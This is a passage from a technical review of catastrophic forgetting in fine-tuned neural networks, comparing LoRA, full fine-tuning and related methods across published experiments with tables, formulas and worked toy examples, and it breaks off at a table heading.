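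The largest reported difference comes from a much smaller model. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, on four tasks in a row: entailment, paraphrase, grammar and sentiment. Between the end of training on each earlier task and the end of the sequence, accuracy on that task fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA, over five runs.

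The fully tuned model still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against LoRA's 59.5%. Adding back the forgotten points suggests that full fine-tuning had averaged about 79% just after learning each task, and LoRA about 60%. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks, so LoRA had very little to forget. The same pattern appeared in a second model, RoBERTa, where LoRA forgot 1.7 points, compared with 24.2 for full fine-tuning, but finished at 59.3%.

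A likely cause is that both methods used the same learning rate. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best with a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Because the two methods performed so differently on the target task, the BERT comparison is weak evidence of how much LoRA forgets once it has learned a task well.

Pandey also froze different shares of the network. Forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the classifier came close to LoRA. Networks with 86.5% or 93.0% frozen behaved much more like fully tuned ones. This suggests that LoRA forgets little because it freezes most of the weights, rather than because its updates are low-rank, although the nearly frozen networks may also have learned little.

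Xia's experiments with CLIP compare the two methods much more fairly. They used 1,480 to 1,880 training images per task. For each method, Xia tried four learning rates and chose the one with the best accuracy on held-out target images. Retention is the share of its original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 that the model kept.

| Target task | Accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Retention, full fine-tuning (%) | Retention, LoRA (%) |
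|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 97.2 | 95.2 | 41.2 | 86.4 |
| Pets | 88.3 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 | 71.2 | 21.4 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 94.6 | 80.8 | 7.0 | 67.2 |

On the first three tasks, LoRA and full fine-tuning have target accuracies within about two points of each other, and on pets LoRA did better on both measures. Differences in learning therefore can't easily explain the gaps of 45 to 76 points in retention. On traffic signs LoRA learned much less, so that row is not a fair comparison. Even at the lowest of the four learning rates, full fine-tuning on satellite images kept only 55.0% of the zero-shot accuracy.

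This is a small study by a single author, with three runs per setting, six epochs of training and one family of models. The amount of forgetting also depends on the old task. The model fully fine-tuned on satellite images kept 83.6% of its zero-shot accuracy on photographs of food, twice the share it kept on CIFAR-100.

Rank probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since ranks of 4 and 16 gave the same ordering as rank 8. Xia's LoRA runs changed only two of the attention matrices in each block, along with the final projection and classifier, whereas full fine-tuning changed the whole image encoder.

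Where the weights change also seems to matter. Tuning only the last block at a high learning rate moved the encoder's weights further than one of the full fine-tuning runs did, yet it kept 83.8% of the zero-shot accuracy, while the full run kept 22.3%. Changing an early block alters the input to every block after it, and the last block has none after it. Xia paired these runs by weight change rather than target accuracy, so last-block tuning may also have learned less. At a lower learning rate, it reached only 88.6% on the satellite images.

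### Comparisons where LoRA forgets as much or more

LoRA and full fine-tuning learned the most similar amounts in a test on a small language model, where LoRA had no advantage. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions from four datasets and trained it on the ones it got wrong, between 272 and 704 per dataset. They then counted how many of those questions it had learned, and how many other questions it had previously answered correctly but now got wrong.

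| Dataset | Learned, full fine-tuning | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full fine-tuning | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

With both methods, the model forgot more answers than it learned. The rank-16 updates again changed only attention matrices, so freezing all the other layers didn't protect the old answers.

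The match is less meaningful than it looks because the learning scores come from the training questions, and a model can memorize those answers without getting better at new questions. Training only on mistakes could also make the model less likely to choose the answer it originally ranked highest, which would lower its accuracy on questions it had been answering correctly.

The choice of optimizer made a much bigger difference in this setting. When Yang and colleagues switched full fine-tuning from plain SGD to Adam, the model learned all 704 medical questions instead of 191 and forgot 181 old ones instead of 264. LoRA and full fine-tuning might therefore differ under Adam, even though they were nearly equal under SGD.

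Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, compared full fine-tuning with many restricted methods on larger models, using 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical ones. Their general score averages tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. The table gives changes in percentage points from the original model, with LoRA at rank 8:

| Model and training data | Target, full fine-tuning | Target, LoRA | General, full fine-tuning | General, LoRA |
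|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +15.3 | +7.2 | −12.7 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | +7.3 | +1.6 | −12.6 | −10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | +6.3 | −3.6 | −13.2 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | +2.8 | −3.1 | −27.0 | −25.0 |

On the Qwen model, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. It lost about 1.1 points of general ability for each point gained in mathematics, compared with 0.8 for full fine-tuning. At other ranks, this loss ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, with no steady trend. On the Llama model, LoRA lowered both general ability and the target score, so it can't have preserved general ability by learning less.

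Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, note that these supervised comparisons used a shared learning rate and one run per configuration. A better rate for LoRA might change the Llama results in particular.

Changing the training signal removed most of the difference between the two methods. With reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, Qwen's mathematics score rose by 12.3 points under full fine-tuning and 11.6 under LoRA. Its general score also rose slightly, by 1.7 and 1.3 points. The methods learned about equally well and neither caused any measured forgetting, so updating every weight was not enough to damage the model's general abilities.

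Two other studies found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA learned less from clinical guidelines and lost 6.0 points on unrelated benchmarks, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning. With a more varied training set, LoRA lost 7.7 points and full fine-tuning lost 4.7. The largest gaps were in following instructions. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that scores on two programming benchmarks dropped further under rank-8 LoRA than under full fine-tuning. That could be a failure to adapt to the new data as well as a loss of old skills.

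*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) offers a possible explanation. LoRA often adds strong singular directions, called intruder dimensions, that barely resemble any in the pretrained matrix. Shrinking them after training barely affected performance on the new task but recovered much of the performance the model had lost on its pretraining data. Because the experiment changed only those directions, it is better evidence that they cause forgetting than a correlation would be. The random initialization of $A$ may contribute to intruder dimensions, since it points the early updates in directions unrelated to the pretrained weights.

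In the same experiments, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task but more after a sequence of tasks, because the intruder dimensions accumulated. This is the opposite of the BERT result, but the two are easier to reconcile if the LoRA updates to BERT were too weak to learn much, since weak updates would leave little to accumulate.

Full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions than LoRA does. Biderman and colleagues found that when training on code, its changes had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA updates. They still barely altered the singular values of the weight matrices, which is possible because a high-rank change can be small in every direction.

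### Same rank, different forgetting

Comparing PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants of LoRA, at the same rank and parameter count tests whether those two quantities alone determine forgetting. If so, the two methods should forget equally. PiSSA starts the trainable product $BA$ from the strongest singular components of the pretrained matrix and freezes the remainder, while MiLoRA starts from the weakest. Ordinary LoRA starts $BA$ at zero. All three begin with a network identical to the pretrained one.

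In the mathematics test by Huang, Peng and colleagues, LoRA, MiLoRA and PiSSA used the same rank and the same 20.19 million trainable parameters, but they lowered Qwen's general score by 7.8, 9.4 and 22.2 points respectively. PiSSA raised the mathematics score by 9.2 points and the other two raised it by a little over 7, a difference too small to explain why PiSSA caused nearly three times as much forgetting as LoRA.

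Li and colleagues compared six restricted methods more carefully, using two language models and 20,000 examples per task. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained every configuration three times. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on general text. LoRA had the smallest average rise in four of six mathematics settings and in both programming settings.

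Training Llama-3.1-8B on programming raised the loss by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA. Performance on the target task was fairly close, with PiSSA 3.5 points ahead on one benchmark and LoRA 0.9 ahead on the other. The differences in forgetting thus persist when each method has a suitable learning rate. The comparison shows that LoRA forgets less than several alternatives with similar numbers of parameters. It did not include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether LoRA forgets less than that.

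Such controls are rare. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced restricted fine-tuning methods. Only seven clearly used validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main competitor.

They also tested which changes cause the forgetting. After training, they restored either the strongest, middle or weakest singular directions of each matrix to their pretrained state. Restoring the strongest ones reduced forgetting the most for all six methods. It also lowered LoRA's mathematics accuracy, by about 1 point on Qwen but by 27 points on Llama. In Llama, the directions responsible for the forgetting held much of what the model had learned from fine-tuning, so undoing the forgetting this way would also remove much of the new skill.

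Starting from the middle singular components may be a better compromise. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) adapted an image network pretrained on ImageNet to 11 smaller classification tasks. They used rank-32 updates that started from different singular components and measured forgetting as the drop in ImageNet accuracy.

| Method | Average target accuracy (%) | Average ImageNet accuracy lost (points) |
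|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2 | 7.1 |
| LoRA | 88.6 | 8.8 |
| PiSSA (strongest components) | 89.1 | 6.5 |
| Components from the 257th onward | 89.2 | 2.6 |

Average target accuracy differs by less than a point, so the methods' forgetting can be compared fairly. LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full fine-tuning, and updating from intermediate components caused far less than either. MiLoRA also caused more forgetting than the intermediate components on most datasets, so forgetting followed a U-shape from the strongest components to the weakest.

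The result for textures contradicts Xia's. On the same dataset, LoRA lost 19.7 points of ImageNet accuracy, while full fine-tuning lost 9.9. Quercia and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs rather than six and used a different pretrained model, a higher rank and a lower learning rate for LoRA. They found that longer training made the U-shape more pronounced, so training length could explain part of the disagreement.

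Tuning the weakest components is surprisingly harmful, given that deleting them from the pretrained network has little effect. The harm occurs because $B$ and $A$ can both move away from the components they started with, and their product then changes components that were supposed to be frozen. Quercia and colleagues found that starting from either the strongest or the weakest components disturbed the strongest ones more than starting from the middle of the range did.

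The advantage is less clear for language models. On mathematics, intermediate components raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy to between 42.5% and 43.0%, compared with 39.5% for PiSSA at its usual learning rate, but they also caused slightly more forgetting. When both methods used the same higher learning rate, intermediate components did better than PiSSA on both accuracy and forgetting, but some PiSSA runs became unstable at that rate.

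Choosing the weights by their effect on old examples can reduce forgetting even with a very large number of trainable parameters. For a small enough step, the change in loss on an old question is

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \sum_j \frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\theta_j$ is a single weight. A negative term means that updating this weight for the new questions hurts the old one. Yang and colleagues froze the weights with negative terms and trained the others, which made up about 42% of the network for the medical questions. They chose the weights using half of the old questions and measured forgetting on the other half. The model forgot 11.6% of those held-out questions, compared with 50.4% under full fine-tuning, and it learned 243 new ones instead of 208. The method needs access to old examples, which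 LoRA does not, but it trained hundreds of millions of weights and still forgot much less.

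## Learning rate and closeness to the pretrained model as rival explanations

Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of millions of weights and still saw little forgetting, which suggests that freezing weights may be only one way to keep a model close to its pretrained state. On this rival explanation, forgetting depends on how far, and in which direction, the model moves from that state. Full fine-tuning would then cause no more forgetting than LoRA, as long as the model stayed close.

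The argument has four premises.

1. A pretrained network is near a minimum of its old loss, so small changes to its weights do little damage, and changes in some directions do less than others.
2. Many settings of the weights fit the new data equally well, and they lie at different distances from the pretrained ones.
3. The learning rate, the optimizer and any penalties added to the loss affect which of these settings full fine-tuning reaches.
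4. With suitable choices, full fine-tuning can therefore forget as little as a method that freezes weights.

The three-weight network already showed that different solutions can fit the same data. To see why direction matters, Liu and colleagues expand the old loss around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. The gradient there is close to zero, which leaves

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$

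where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. For a single layer whose weights change by $\Delta W$, they simplify this to a multiple of $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W x\|^2$, where $x$ is the layer's input on pretraining data. Suppose those inputs have an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A change that responds only to the first direction then costs 400 times as much as an equally large change that responds only to the second.

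The expansion holds only for small changes to a network that has finished training on its old task. A network with a new, random head is not near a minimum of any old loss, so this argument barely applies to Kumar and colleagues' comparisons.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to a small group of weights, the output embeddings of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. In the linear models, a weight that the examples do not touch gets no gradient. A language model's output layer works differently, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the others. The output embedding of an absent token therefore gets a tiny gradient at every step, always in the direction that makes the token less likely, and Adam scales these gradients up into full-sized updates.

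Correcting this in the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without hurting performance on the new task. Training was unstable in the eighth. LoRA usually leaves the output embeddings frozen. Making them trainable alongside LoRA increased forgetting 23-fold, so part of LoRA's advantage may come from freezing this one layer.

### Comparing methods over many learning rates

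Liu and colleagues tested the rival explanation by varying the learning rate. They pretrained GPT-2-small, a language model with about 123 million weights, on 8 billion tokens of web text. They then tuned it on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions with worked answers, using four learning rates for full fine-tuning and five for LoRA at each of four ranks. They evaluated each run every 300 steps, which gave about 20 checkpoints per run with different amounts of learning and forgetting.

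For every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. LoRA did tend to forget less when each method used the learning rate at which it learned best. Full fine-tuning did better once lower rates were included, because it too can forget much less if it learns somewhat less.

The same was true of Llama-2-7B, in a setup that closely followed Biderman and colleagues' mathematics experiment. At the best learning rate for mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as in the earlier work. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two sets of results are compatible, and that the earlier comparison considered only one rate per method. But this settles less than it seems to, because they compared the two methods only on mathematics. Biderman and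 colleagues' clearest evidence for LoRA came from code, and their mathematics results already favoured full fine-tuning over the course of training.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports similar forgetting from full fine-tuning and LoRA, with LoRA applied to all the attention and linear layers. It suggests that the models could already translate well, so neither method had to change them much.

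Liu and colleagues also found that models forgot least when tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain them. This held for AdamW and for Muon, which spreads each update almost evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. Their explanation for AdamW is that it produces sparse activations, with a few large values and many near zero. AdamW also changes every weight by a similar amount. If that amount is at most $\epsilon$, the update changes any output of a layer with input $x$ by at most $\epsilon\sum_j |x_j|$. For an input of length 1 with 4,096 values, the sum is 64 if all the values are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. AdamW's updates therefore change a layer's output much less when its input is sparse.

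SGD forgot considerably more than either for the same amount of learning. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mrabah and colleagues' success with SGD on CLIP, because they measured accuracy on the new task, and Liu and colleagues modified SGD by rescaling its update in every layer to a fixed size.

### Does this carry over to small datasets?

One pass through MetaMathQA covers about 390,000 examples, which gives a model thousands of steps to learn at a low rate. A dataset of a few thousand examples gives it far fewer, unless training repeats them many times. Liu and colleagues also tuned on about 51,000 general instructions and 110,000 programming problems, but only to compare optimizers.

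Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught models facts about 200 fictional authors with 3,600 question-answer pairs. Full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these facts from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its average score on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. They then chose the highest learning rate that kept the drop in general performance below 2 points on validation data. This reduced the benchmark drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. LoRA reached 82.3% accuracy on the facts, with a benchmark drop of 7.4 points.

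So at this size, a low rate reduced forgetting largely by reducing learning. Training lasted at most five epochs, or about 1,100 steps, and more steps might have helped. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small models pretrained on English continued training on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting but needed more steps.

Smaller batches also give more training steps from the same data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose and call software tools, with two passes through the data. Lowering both the learning rate and the batch size reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points, or one question on the 97-question test, but preserved 9.27 points of general ability. Choosing settings by the new-task score alone would have selected the run that lost much more general ability.

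In Xia's CLIP experiments, by contrast, full fine-tuning on 1,600 satellite images retained much less of the model's old abilities than LoRA did, even at the lowest learning rate tested. So low learning rates seem to protect old abilities on some small datasets, but it is uncertain whether they make full fine-tuning better than LoRA on those datasets. None of these small-dataset experiments compared both methods over all learning rates and checkpoints, which Liu and colleagues did with a much larger dataset.

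### Equal training loss, different forgetting

A lower learning rate might cause less forgetting only because the model has learned less. Rofin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on example conversations. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and tracked accuracy on six tests of general ability. Fine-tuning reduced that accuracy at every rate, but higher rates reduced it more at any given training loss.

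Rofin and colleagues also measured how much the features changed. Because a layer's activations vary mostly within a limited set of directions, they compared the main $k$ directions before and after fine-tuning by averaging the $k$ angles between the two sets. The average is zero if the directions are the same. At equal training loss, higher learning rates rotated the directions further.

To explain this, they looked at what happens within a single update. For the first 100 steps, they evaluated the model partway along each update, at a fraction $\alpha$ of the full step. The angle grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, while the loss $\ell(\alpha)$ fell more and more slowly. The rotation paid for each unit of progress,

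$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0) - \ell(\alpha)},$$

therefore rises with the size of the step. If the loss along the step is $(1-\alpha)^2$, for example, a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.19, at a cost of 0.53 per unit. A step of 1 lowers it by 1, at a cost of 1 per unit.

This can't be the whole explanation, because changes from successive steps don't simply add up. In the one-layer linear model, gradient descent ends at the same weights with any learning rate for which it converges, regardless of the loss's curvature along the way. The effect must therefore depend on something that model lacks, such as a second layer or an optimizer like Adam.

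Rofin and colleagues did reproduce the effect in a two-layer network, where each overall weight is a product $u_iv_i$ of two trainable numbers. They pretrained the network with one set of features, then fine-tuned it on a task that needed a partly different set. High learning rates mostly erased the features used only in pretraining, while low ones kept more of them, even though all runs reached nearly zero training loss.

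In the language-model comparison, equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new conversations, and Rofin and colleagues say their results cannot show how best to balance that performance against forgetting. The experiment with English and Spanish text is a useful check in a much smaller model.

### Why the linear theory still predicts damage

These results need not contradict the linear theory, in which full fine-tuning does damage even in the limit of infinitely small steps. In the theory, Kumar and colleagues compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, while in the experiments, Rofin and colleagues compare full fine-tuning at different learning rates.

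In the theory, the damage to the pretrained features comes from their coupling with the head, which persists however small the training steps are. Larger steps can change the result, but lowering the learning rate removes only the effect of step size.

In small linear networks, larger steps can do less damage. In the three-input example used for first-layer tuning, the correct prediction on the uncovered axis is 1. Training with infinitely small steps raises the model's prediction to 1.495, while ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 ends at about 1.44. The first step changes only the first layer, because the feature weight for the new input starts at zero and the head gets no gradient from it. This shifts the balance between the layers and leaves the head smaller. Rofin and colleagues found that larger steps do more damage in language models, so this interaction between the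 layers does not explain their result.

The overall learning rate and the ratio between the layers' rates also have different effects. Lowering every rate together brings the three-input network closer to 1.495, while lowering only the head's rate, as in the earlier calculation, brings it closer to the correct answer.

### Keeping every weight trainable

If closeness is what matters, training can enforce it directly. The simplest way is to add a penalty $\lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ controls the penalty's strength. Gouk and colleagues' method, which pulls weights back to within a set radius, has a similar effect, although they used it to improve accuracy on the new task.

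A plain distance penalty treats all directions alike. Elastic weight consolidation replaces it with

$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of old examples with respect to weight $i$. It holds a weight tightly if the old predictions are sensitive to it and lets the others move. This is a rough version of the curvature term in Liu and colleagues' expansion, with one number per weight in place of the full matrix. It needs examples that resemble the old data.

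Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, applied such a penalty to LoRA's weights while tuning a Llama model on mathematics. The penalty balanced learning and forgetting better than several other ways of protecting important weights, and they needed only a small amount of substitute data to estimate $F_i$. The result supports the idea of protecting particular directions, but the experiment didn't test full fine-tuning.

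Prashant and colleagues used their set of invented facts to test three methods that train every weight. The table shows accuracy on the new facts and the average change on the general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
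| Distance penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The distance penalty reduced forgetting by 44% on the first model and 29% on the second, while barely reducing accuracy. On Llama, though, LoRA lost only 5.3 points and reached 82.0% accuracy, so the penalty was not clearly better than freezing.

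**Loss-adaptive learning rates.** Prashant and colleagues' own method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the current training loss is high. They derive it from a bound on how much one step of SGD can raise the old loss. A step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$ changes the log-probability of any old example by at most a constant times $\eta\|g\|$, plus a smaller term in $\eta^2\|g\|^2$. The gradient comes from the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to at most $\sqrt{2L}$, where $L$ is the training loss. Together these give

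$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L.$$

Setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$ keeps the main term constant. The learning rate is then half its base value at a loss of 4 and double at a loss of 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate. Loss is usually highest early in training, so the smallest steps usually come then, which is also when Rofin and colleagues saw most of the difference between learning rates appear.

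FINCH nearly eliminated forgetting on Qwen3-4B and learned about as many new facts as ordinary fine-tuning. Across two models and three tasks, it reduced the total general loss from 61.9 points to 3.9. The proof explains less of this success than it seems to. The bound on the total grows with the number of steps, and it assumes SGD, whereas the experiments used AdamW. The factor $\sqrt{L}$ comes from the size of the gradient, which Adam largely divides out. In the same experiments, lowering the maximum gradient size from 1 to 0.01 reduced Qwen3-4B's general loss only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

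Prashant and colleagues also chose the checkpoints for ordinary fine-tuning by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues' result with 97 test questions shows how much unnecessary forgetting this can cause. A constant learning rate chosen for both accuracy on the new task and retention of earlier abilities might have closed some of the gap.

**Interpolation.** WiSE-FT combines the pretrained and tuned weights after training, using $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_{\text{tuned}}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined model forgot much more than the ordinary fine-tuned models, which is surprising because the method is meant to move a model back towards its starting point. This may be partly due to how the runs were chosen. If the combined model has to score well on the new facts, the best run may be one whose weights moved unusually far before averaging.

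Averaging the weights also doesn't average the outputs. In the three-input example, the network with weights halfway between the pretrained and fully tuned ones predicts 0.83 on the new axis, where the correct answer is 2, and 1.25 on the uncovered axis, where the correct answer is 1. It keeps half of full tuning's error on the uncovered axis but only 42% of what full tuning learned on the new one. Stopping training early gave a better prediction on the new axis, 1.0, with the same error on the uncovered axis, but it did worse on the axis that was already right.

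Penalties can also act on features. Mukhoti and colleagues penalized the distance between each image's features before and after fine-tuning. This can be stricter than necessary, because rotating all the features together moves every one of them, but a new linear probe would work as well on the rotated features as on the originals.

*Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) instead preserves relations between images. For each image in a batch, the method finds its nearest neighbours in the pretrained feature space. A penalty then pulls those neighbours together in the new feature space and pushes other images away, weighted by their original similarity. A small batch contains only a few kinds of image, so the method also generates artificial features from the real ones to fill in the neighbourhoods.

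In end-to-end fine-tuning on ten image-classification tasks, this caused much less forgetting than matching each image's features separately, without lowering accuracy on the new tasks. Forgetting also correlated more closely with a measure of distance between whole feature distributions than with the average distance each feature had moved. This fits Kumar and colleagues' experiments, in which feature movement was weakly linked to accuracy.

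### Closeness of outputs

Distance can also be measured in a model's outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods, and the best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task,

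$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the pretrained and tuned models give to answer $y$. If the pretrained model gave two answers a probability of 50% each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

Their most controlled test used a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They tuned it further on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different outputs were equally accurate. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in language models. Neither the size of the weight change nor the sparsity of the updates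 predicted forgetting consistently.

Shenfeld and colleagues then constructed fully correct labels that stayed as close as possible to the pretrained network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the outputs the network learns while keeping supervised training.

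Output divergence on the new task doesn't always determine how much a model forgets, though. In the three-weight network, first-layer tuning, linear probing and full fine-tuning change the output for the training example equally, but their outputs for the other input differ. Output divergence probably predicts forgetting best when the new examples use many of the same features as the old tasks.

Researchers also disagree about why reinforcement learning keeps the outputs close to the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to training on the model's own answers. Joshi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere could compete with a method that trains on the model's own answers, when they chose settings for both learning and retention. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, one supervised configuration matched the gains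 of reinforcement learning with essentially no loss of earlier abilities. This doesn't contradict the link with KL divergence, because a lower learning rate may also keep the outputs close. But it suggests that a model can stay close without learning from its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had also compared dozens of settings, so the disagreement may come from differences in the models or in the ranges of settings each group searched.

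Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained a model with 120 billion weights to take better actions in programming tasks. They penalized changes in the probabilities it assigned to its reasoning and set a small target for how far its weights could move. The released model solved 69.1% of the tasks in a command-line benchmark, up from 60.7%, although the adapted weights had changed by only about 0.003% of their overall size. Checkpoints whose weights had moved further solved fewer tasks.

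They used LoRA, so the experiment doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have done as well. It also revealed a practical limit on staying close to the pretrained model. When they stored the combined weights in a standard 16-bit format, rounding removed about two-thirds of the update. They therefore included the rounding in training, which didn't preserve more of the update but let training optimize the part that survived.

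## How pretraining affects what fine-tuning erases

Most of the experiments so far varied only how a given pretrained model was fine-tuned. But what a model loses during fine-tuning also depends on how it was pretrained, including the scale of its initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer.

### Same predictions, different damage

In the three-input example used for first-layer tuning, rescaling the layers changed how much damage full fine-tuning did, though not the pretrained predictions. To find the damage for any scale, multiply the pretrained head by $s$ and divide the first layer by $s$, which gives $v = s$ and $b = (1/s,\, 1/s,\, 0)$. Fitting the two examples again requires $v\,b_1 = 1$ and $v\,b_3 = 2$, and $b_2$ stays at $1/s$ because no example covers axis 2. The balance invariant then gives

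$$v^2 - \frac{5}{v^2} = s^2 - \frac{1}{s^2},$$

which determines the final head. The prediction on axis 2 is $v/s$.

| Pretrained head | Pretrained first layer | Final head | Prediction on axis 2 (correct: 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.189 | 1.095 | 9.5% |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.495 | 1.495 | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | (2, 2, 0) | 1.021 | 2.043 | 104% |

With a large head, the first layer gets the larger gradients and most of the learning happens there, so the result is close to first-layer tuning. With a small head and large features, the head more than doubles in size, and so does the output on axis 2.

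Gradient flow conserves the same invariant during pretraining, so the initial weights determine which of these networks pretraining produces. If they are very small, the head ends pretraining at about 1.19 in this example, and the error after fine-tuning is 36%.

A large head helps here only because the pretrained head was already correct. If all the labels double instead, and the only example is on axis 1, the correct prediction on axis 2 is 2. Full fine-tuning then predicts 1.07, 1.41 and 1.86 for pretrained heads of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the network with the smallest head is closest to 2.

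### Which features are cheap to change

Anguita worked out how the initial scale affects fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks, the kind in which Rofin and colleagues reproduced their learning-rate effect. Each input represents one feature, and its overall weight $\beta$ is the product of a first-layer weight $w$ and a head weight $v$. The network has two copies of each pair and subtracts one product from the other, so that $\beta$ can start at zero and take either sign.

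The initial weights have an absolute scale, $c = w^2 + v^2$, and a relative scale, $\lambda = (w^2 - v^2)/c$. The relative scale is near $-1$ if the head is much larger than the first layer and near 1 if the head is much smaller. After pretraining, every head weight is reset to a fixed value $\gamma$, and the two copies are made equal so that the network's output is zero again.

Among all the weights that fit the target examples, gradient flow reaches those with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q(\beta_d)$, where

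$$q(\beta_d) = \frac{m_d}{4}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 + \frac{4\beta_d^2}{m_d^2}} + \frac{2\beta_d}{m_d}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta_d}{m_d}\right),$$

$$m_d = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_{\text{pre},d}/c)^2}\right) + 2\gamma^2.$$

The last term is $\gamma^2$ in the theorem's statement but $2\gamma^2$ in its proof. The quantity $m_d$ is the sum of the squared weights for feature $d$ when fine-tuning begins. The penalty describes which solution training reaches, even though it is not added to the loss.

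If $\beta_d$ is small compared with $m_d$, the penalty is about $\beta_d^2/(2m_d)$. Fine-tuning then spreads its changes over many features and favours those that pretraining made large. If $\beta_d$ is large compared with $m_d$, the penalty grows almost in proportion to $|\beta_d|$, which favours solutions with few features and depends only weakly on pretraining. Anguita calls the first kind of training "lazy" and the second "rich", and distinguishes four regimes:

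| Regime | Settings that lead to it | Solutions it favours |
|---|---|---|
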